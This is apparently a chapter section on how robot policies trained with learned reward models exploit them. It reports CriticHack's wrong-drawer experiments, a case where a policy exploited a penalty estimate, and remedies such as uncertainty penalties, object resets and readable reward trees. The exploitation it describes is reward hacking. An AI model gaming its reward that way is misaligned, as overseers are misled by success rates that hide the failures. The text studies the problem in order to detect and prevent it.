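A policy can also exploit a reward model without leaving familiar situations. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, asked a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Its initial policy succeeded 17% of the time and opened the upper drawer by mistake 14% of the time. They then trained it further on the scores of two general reward models from the previous section, Robometer and RoboReward:

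| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| The simulator's own measure of completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Someone who checked only the success rate would conclude that all three rewards worked. The problem carried over to a real arm. In 120 trials per condition, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% to 24% after training on Robometer's scores, but only to 10% after training on the simulator's measure.

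Overall accuracy also hides the problem. Robometer scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time. For failures involving the wrong drawer, this falls to 54%, barely better than chance. The overall figure is higher because most failures involve little progress and are easy to recognise.

To explain the result, Luo and colleagues use a formula for training that limits how far the policy departs from its initial behaviour. If every run with outcome $c$ had the same score $r_c$, the new probability of that outcome would be

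$$p_{\text{new}}(c) \propto p_{\text{old}}(c)\, \exp(r_c/\beta)$$

A smaller $\beta$ allows larger changes. Successes averaged a score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all runs 0.32, so the other failures averaged about 0.18. With an illustrative $\beta$ of 0.5, success would rise from 17% to 30% of runs and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. Both would replace low-scoring failures, even though success still has the highest score. In actual training, success rose to about 27% and wrong-drawer failures to about 25%.

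This suggests a check researchers can make before training. They run the initial policy a few hundred times, label the results, and see whether a particular failure scores higher than the behaviour it could replace. The check was right in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, for example, they predicted that the robot would stack the wrong block more often, and the rate rose from 20% to 69%. But the check covers only failures that someone has thought to label, and the nine studies used only two tasks between them.

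They also found a fix for policies trained in simulation. After each run, a program puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, renders the images again and has Robometer score the new images. An arm that opened the wrong drawer gets no credit for it. On the real robot, this reduced wrong-drawer failures from 24% to 11%, while the success rate stayed about the same. A real kitchen can't be reset this way, and some unmentioned objects matter. If the arm knocked over a vase on its way to the drawer, the program would put the vase back before Robometer scored the images.

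### Can other remedies prevent this?

Collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's runs lets annotators reject mistakes as they appear. This helped Christiano and colleagues in Pong, but when Tien and colleagues added such comparisons in 50 rounds, the policy still performed poorly. New comparisons may help only if they outweigh the pattern in the earlier ones, and they can't help if annotators don't notice what is wrong.

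Another remedy is to *penalise uncertainty*. Suppose three reward models score the cup at 130 cm as 30, 10 and −40. The average is 0, the same score as leaving it on the table. Subtracting the standard deviation lowers the score to −29, so leaving the cup on the table now scores higher. The drone method from an earlier section instead adds a bonus for disagreement, which makes sense when an annotator will soon compare the resulting clips. But models trained on the same carries may all learn that further is better, in which case they will agree and the penalty will have little effect.

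Researchers can also *keep the policy close to the recorded data*. Shin and colleagues learn a distribution over possible rewards and combine it with offline reinforcement learning. The policy penalty in STAR, described earlier, serves the same purpose. Tien and colleagues had less success with a network that estimated how far the policy had strayed from the data. They subtracted this estimate from the reward at four strengths, and the policy learned to exploit the estimate as well. Staying close to the data can't prevent failures already in it. In the drawer experiments, wrong-drawer failures became more common the further the policy moved from its initial behaviour, so gentler training only slowed the increase.

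### Reward models that engineers can read

An engineer can check a readable reward model for mistakes before any robot trains on it. The reward trees of Bewley and colleagues, introduced in the second section, allow this because their rules are simple tests, such as whether an aircraft's altitude is below 50. The researchers trained trees and neural networks on 1,000 scripted comparisons for each of three simulated flying tasks. In the table, a score of 0 means the policy did as well as one using the true reward, and 1 means it did no better than acting at random.

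| Task | Neural network | Reward tree |
|---|---|---|
| Flying in formation | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Chasing another aircraft | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Landing | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The trees did slightly worse but were small enough to inspect. The best tree for the chasing task sorted steps into 17 groups. It had correctly learned to penalise flying below an altitude of 50, but its rules didn't distinguish between distances below 43.3, although the ideal distance was 20. It also used features that weren't part of the true reward, a sign of causal confusion, though some of them may have helped the policy learn. One group gave a reward to an aircraft that was much too far away. Bewley and colleagues traced this to a single step from one run, which would be very hard to do with a neural network.

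A tree for the coffee arm would probably give every position beyond its last threshold the same reward, so spilling coffee on the guest would wrongly earn as much as putting the cup on the table. But an engineer could see that the tree had no rule for going too far. The method needs a list of meaningful measurements, so it doesn't suit a model that works directly from camera images. The experiments also didn't test whether people who hadn't built the trees could find the errors.

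If the reward model is a neural network, researchers can calculate how much the reward changes when they alter each input slightly. Tien and colleagues did this for the feeding robot and found that the reward kept increasing as the spoon moved past the mouth, where a correct reward would have started to fall.

### Who judges the robots?

People often have no part in testing these methods. According to a review by Muslimani and Taylor, cited in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), fewer than half of the algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 had been tested with people other than the authors. The share for which people judged the final behaviour is probably smaller, because many studies collect answers from people and then score the result with a task reward.

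In a typical case, *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that policies averaged 78.6 on the benchmark when they learned from a program's answers and 75.5 when they learned from people's. On one set of walking recordings, the score fell from 108.1 with the program's answers to 90.8 with people's. The people may have made mistakes, or they may have preferred a way of walking that the task reward doesn't favour. The benchmark score can't distinguish these explanations, but asking people to compare the two walks might show which is right.

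Other studies involve people but rely on a known reward for at least part of the evaluation. In *CRED* (2026), 25 participants each answered six comparisons per task, and the researchers measured how closely the learned rewards correlated with reference rewards. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) had ten experts try two methods of giving feedback and used the true reward to count their mistakes. The new method led to better policies in seven of the ten sessions, which would happen by chance about one time in six. The researchers say the sample is too small for statistical significance.

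A task reward is easy to compute, repeatable and good for detecting a robot that spins instead of reaching its target, but much less useful for detecting differences in taste. The eight participants in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* often gave different ratings to runs with similar task returns.
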